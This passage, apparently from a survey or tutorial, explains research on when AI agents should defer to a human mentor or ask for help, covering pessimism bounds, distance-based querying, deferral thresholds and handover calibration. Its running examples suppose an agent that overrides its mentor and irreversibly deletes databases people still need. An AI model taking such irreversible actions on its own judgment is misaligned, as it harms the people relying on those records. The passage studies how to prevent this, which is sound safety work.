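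They also prove a safety result about events that have never happened, such as the loss of all the company's records. The probability that the agent ever causes such an event for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β)/w.

Here w is the prior weight of a disaster model, which matches the true world until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until the event, the disaster model and the true model make identical predictions, so experience cannot reduce the weight of the disaster model relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the disaster model. Any plan that would cause the event immediately then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses another plan or defers.

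The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even think of it. But β may have to be extremely close to 1. A value of 0.95 guarantees nothing unless w is above 0.05. If w is one in a million, limiting the probability to 1% requires β = 0.99999999. The theorem also covers harmless events, so an agent this pessimistic would rarely be the first to try anything new, even where the mentor is wrong to avoid it.

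The agent can still improve on its mentor by choosing better among actions the mentor already takes. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

Both results assume that the true world and the mentor's actual policy are among the agent's models, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The safety result also needs the models to include the disaster version of the true world. A long enough list of models makes these assumptions reasonable, but then nobody can compute the posterior in practice. The performance results apply only in the long run, with no limit on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level.

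### Asking when a case is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the posterior with a measure of distance. Its agent sees a series of cases, each described by n numbers. In each case it either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe (any irreparable harm) in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it in every round. The agent never observes these payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was.

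The agent can transfer what it learns from one case to another because of an assumption called *local generalization*. Let μ(x, a) be the payoff of action a in case x, and m(x) the mentor's action there. For any two cases x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ κ × (distance between x and x′),

where κ is a constant. In other words, copying what the mentor did in a very similar case is nearly as safe as asking again.

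The agent keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following. It asks for help at random in a small share of rounds and reduces the weight of policies that predicted the wrong action. In each new case, it draws a policy according to these weights and finds the nearest stored case in which the mentor chose the action that policy recommends. If the distance is above a set limit, the agent asks the mentor, copies the answer and stores the case. Otherwise it usually acts alone.

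The weights limit how often the agent acts differently from the mentor, and the distance check limits the harm each time to κ times the distance limit. Multiplying these two limits bounds the total harm.

The distance check does not use the agent's confidence. The maths-trained model described earlier was about 99% confident on SimpleQA questions and right 5% of the time, so no confidence threshold below 0.99 would have stopped it. A distance check could have, if the questions were far enough from its training problems. The check also counts only cases where the mentor took the action the agent is considering, so a hundred similar databases that the mentor kept are not evidence that deleting this one is safe.

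This moves the difficulty to measuring distance, which can fail as it did for the Wasserstein ball, where a yearly tax database looked almost the same as an abandoned one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) compares its need for exact distances to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. The credal ensembles discussed earlier picked out the unfamiliar image in only about 80% of pairs.

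### Sublinear regret and sublinear queries

In these papers, *regret* is how much worse the agent does than its mentor would have done. Total regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that the average per round goes to 0. For example, if total regret is √T, it is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

That is good enough for most tasks, but 1,000 irreparable errors are unacceptable even when spread over a million rounds. The 2024 paper therefore requires total regret to go to 0 as T grows, which it calls *subconstant* regret. The agent can achieve this because it is designed for a particular T and uses a stricter distance limit when T is larger. The number of questions only has to be sublinear in T, so the agent may never stop asking, but the share of rounds in which it asks shrinks as T grows.

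Plaut and colleagues prove that, with local generalization alone, an agent whose number of questions grows sublinearly with the number of rounds is nearly certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe that its mentor would have avoided. Their proof divides the possible cases into many short stretches, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one stretch does not help in the others. An agent that asks in only a few stretches has to guess in the rest. With κ = 1, 10,000 rounds and 1,000 stretches, an agent that guesses throughout has about a 29% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With 100 million rounds and a million stretches, the chance is about four in a million.

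The positive result therefore also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of policies that an agent could learn from examples if mistakes were harmless. The agent's regret then goes to 0, and the number of questions it asks grows sublinearly.

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same series of cases. The 2025 paper deals with actions that change what happens next, and compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned in a separate run from the same start. If an agent destroys a company's records in the first week, the comparison therefore counts the resulting losses in every later week. Cohen and Hutter's long-run result is weaker in this respect, because it compares the two policies from wherever the agent has ended up. If the agent has already lost the records, the mentor also starts without them.

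Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the number of questions are both still sublinear in this harder setting. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, both grow like T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where n is the number of values that describe a case. The next table leaves out the constants, so it shows only how the share of steps with a question depends on n.

| Numbers describing a case (n) | Share of steps with a question when T is a million | Steps needed to reduce the share to 10% |
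|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

A real description of a database could easily use a hundred numbers, and the agent would then ask its mentor almost all the time. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect starting with existing records to help considerably, because the agent wouldn't have to cover every kind of case with its own questions.

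### Why the mentor sets the standard

These guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, not with the best possible policy. An untried action could be wonderful or disastrous, and without help the agent can find out which only by trying it. The mentor's behaviour is the only evidence available without taking that risk, so the strongest possible guarantee is that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor. If the mentor regularly deletes databases that people need, an agent that does the same has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no reliably safe mentor exists for some high-stakes use, it may be better not to use AI for it.

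Plaut and colleagues' agents learn only from the mentor's actions, so they cannot discover that the mentor is wrong. They learn when they can safely act without asking, which makes the results of limited use in deciding when to override the mentor. Cohen and Hutter's agent can discover that the mentor is wrong because it also observes rewards. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy in which an agent approaches the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result requires a finite number of states and hypotheses.

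### When deferring hides the outcome

To learn when to override its mentor, a learner needs cases that show whether the mentor was wrong. Deferring can prevent the learner from getting that evidence. If a junior doctor gives the consultant's dose and the patient slowly recovers, nobody learns whether the junior doctor's own dose would have worked better.

A cautious threshold can become permanent if deferring produces no outcomes. In the invented record, the interval for reports of 0.93 ran from 0.65 to just under 0.90, so a learner with a threshold of 0.9 should defer. If the designer later improves the learner and the mentor is now wrong in 97% of such cases, overriding would be better by 0.7 units per case. The learner would still defer, because without new outcomes its interval would not change.

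One remedy is for the learner to record its probability and preferred action whenever it would override the mentor, and then defer. This adds no risk and covers every disagreement, including those about irreversible actions. But the learner finds out whether it was right only if the outcome becomes visible even when it defers. This often happens with databases, because a database that the company keeps can still turn out to be useful, but it usually doesn't happen with doses.

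Even with databases, the designer has to wait long enough before scoring the learner's record. Suppose the learner wanted to delete 100 databases, of which 80 are useless and 20 are needed once a year, each in a random month. After one month, about 98 of them will have had no users. A designer who scored the record then would conclude that the learner was right 98% of the time, when the true figure is 80%, and would let it override its mentor.

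Another remedy is to let the learner override only when it can undo the action. The learner can then see what an override does, including side effects that no record of intentions could reveal, such as a program that crashes when the database disappears. Trials can still lead to losses, though. The 40 overrides in the invented record lost 40 units more than deferring would have.

Results from reversible cases may not carry over to irreversible ones. For example, a company may back up databases according to how much it needs them, so the learner's error rate could be different for databases without a backup. Sometimes the designer can replace an irreversible action with a reversible test, such as disconnecting a database for a while before deleting it. Disconnecting it for a month would reveal daily use but would probably miss use for a yearly tax return.

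The mentor can also review disagreements later, with more time and perhaps with the learner's reasons. This works for doses as well as databases, and it can reveal slips, such as advice based on an outdated list, but not mistakes that the mentor would make again. Suppose the mentor was wrong in 93 of 100 disagreements but recognises only 60% of those errors on a second look. The review would count about 56 correct overrides, far too few to pass a threshold of 0.9. A mentor who gives in too easily would make the count too high. Asking someone else to review the cases, without saying whose answer was whose, would reduce both problems.

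For databases, a long record of intended overrides is probably the best start, because only this method provides real outcomes for irreversible cases without taking the risk. For doses, the designer has to rely more on review and carefully limited trials. With any method, the cases should include a random sample of disagreements, since people tend to review the ones that look surprising.

### Learning a threshold during deployment

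A learner can also fail to observe outcomes when it acts alone. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers a question itself or passes it to a human expert, who is always right. The system learns whether the model's answer was correct only if it defers, and only after the expert has worked through the queue.

A system that relies on the observed average accuracy can trust the model too early. If the first few answers the expert checks at some confidence level happen to be right, the system will stop deferring at that level and get no further evidence that could correct the mistake.

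Saketos and colleagues avoid this with KL-PBD, a method that uses a lower confidence limit instead of the average. With no evidence, the limit is 0 and the system defers if the queue allows it. The limit rises as the expert confirms more answers. In their main experiments, with 100,000 questions, the system trusts a confidence level after 39 correct answers in a row at that level, whatever the state of the queue.

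In this setting, the system gathers evidence by deferring, so caution also helps it learn. If the learner can't observe outcomes when it defers, the same caution stops it from ever collecting the evidence that would justify an override. The method also depends on an expert who is never wrong. With a fallible mentor, the system would learn how often the model agrees with the mentor, and it would count every correct override as an error.

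The threshold also depends on how busy the expert is. Saketos and colleagues set the loss at 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for deferring, and 0.03 per question for each round of waiting. Without a queue, the model should answer alone when its accuracy is at least 0.75. When the expert has only a 35% chance of finishing a review in each round, the threshold is at most about 0.69, and it falls further as the queue grows. This makes sense for ordinary questions. For irreversible actions, such as deleting something, the designer should either set the loss from a mistake high enough that a busy mentor doesn't justify acting alone, or forbid acting alone.

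The researchers tested two Qwen models on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and NuminaMath, and on medical exam questions, MedMCQA. They had each model answer every question 20 times and used the agreement between the answers as its confidence. On the maths problems, a system that treated this confidence as accurate did about as well as one that learned from the expert. On the medical questions, the first system's regret was 20 to 65 times that of KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant of the researchers' method. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret for every combination of model and dataset, so some caution was necessary, but the original method was more cautious than it needed to be.

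### How choosing a threshold changes the cases

A designer can also set the threshold before deployment, using trial runs. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) tests this on agents that carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based world, and navigate simple grids in MiniGrid. A small language model chooses each action, and a larger model takes over when the small one is too uncertain. The researchers ran the small model alone for 100 episodes and set the threshold so that the larger model would have been called about five times per episode.

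On ALFWorld, the small model Qwen3-80B succeeded in 68% of episodes alone, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 78% alone, and Qwen3-80B succeeded in 81% when GPT-5.2 took over its most uncertain steps. Handing over random steps instead gave 77%, so about 70% of the improvement came simply from involving the stronger model, and the rest came from choosing which steps to hand over. The uncertainty measures were only moderately informative. In the trial runs, a bad step had higher uncertainty than a good one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

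On ALFWorld, the threshold was meant to produce five calls to the larger model per episode, but the agents made only 2.9 to 3.7. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the trial runs contained only situations that the small model had reached on its own. Once the larger model starts to help, the agent reaches different situations, with different levels of uncertainty. Random handovers also fell short, at 2.7 to 3.7 calls. These happen with a fixed probability at each step, so the episodes must have been shorter than in the trials, which probably explains much of the threshold's shortfall too.

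In this experiment, the shift did little harm. It could be more serious for a learner that overrides its mentor, because its overrides can remove the cases it gets right. Suppose the learner deletes 100 backed-up databases, 95 of which are useless, and the company restores the other five. Next month it wants to delete those five again, along with 20 new ones, of which 19 are useless. Its success rate has fallen from 95% to 76% (19 of 25), although neither the learner nor the company has changed. A learner that remembered which databases the company had restored would avoid this error.

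Piatrashyn and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold during a warm-up run with handovers switched on, adjusting it until the number of calls is right. A designer could do the same with reversible overrides, adjusting the threshold until the success rate is high enough. This would help with the shift but not with late warnings. On ALFWorld, most handovers came late in an episode, because the small model became more uncertain after it had gone wrong. A handover would then come too late to fix an irreversible early mistake.

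### Widening the band for unfamiliar cases

Gathering evidence narrows the error band, but only for cases like those in the evidence. Suppose a learner has made 1,000 overrides on familiar databases and was right in 960. The company then acquires a firm with a different type of database, on which the learner is right only half the time. If the designer keeps a single record for both types, the learner's overall success rate doesn't fall to 90% until it has made 150 overrides on the new type. With backups, each of these overrides loses an average of four units compared with deferring, or 600 in total. A longer history makes this worse, because after 10,000 earlier overrides with the same success rate, it would take 1,500 new ones to bring the average down to 90%.

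Cohen and Hutter's disaster model illustrates why the old record can't establish whether the learner is reliable on unfamiliar databases. The 1,000 results are equally probable under a model in which the learner is reliable everywhere and one in which it is reliable only on familiar databases, so collecting more such results doesn't change the two models' relative weights.

The designer can instead let the band widen with distance, by applying an assumption like local generalization to the learner's calibration error. If the error is at most ε₀ on familiar cases and grows by at most κ for each unit of distance d from them, the band for a new case is

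ε = ε₀ + κd.

With ε₀ = 0.02, κ = 0.01 and t* = 0.9, the unanimity rule gives a threshold of 0.92 for familiar databases and 0.97 for databases five units away. At eight units or more, the learner never overrides. Establishing an ε₀ of 0.005 would take a great deal of evidence, and with t* = 0.99 the learner would still stop overriding at half a unit.

Plaut's algorithms work without a value for κ, but this formula requires one. A designer can estimate κ from past shifts, as with the radius of a ball, by measuring how fast the learner's error grew with distance. The estimate could still be too low for a new type of database. The width of a symmetric band usually doesn't affect the decision under the midpoint rule, so a designer using that rule would have to extend the band mainly downwards.

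The band can narrow again once the learner has outcomes for the new type of database. Asking the mentor isn't enough, because the answer shows only what the mentor would do, not whether that would be right. Until it has those outcomes, the learner can use a threshold of 0.92 for the old databases and defer on all the new ones.
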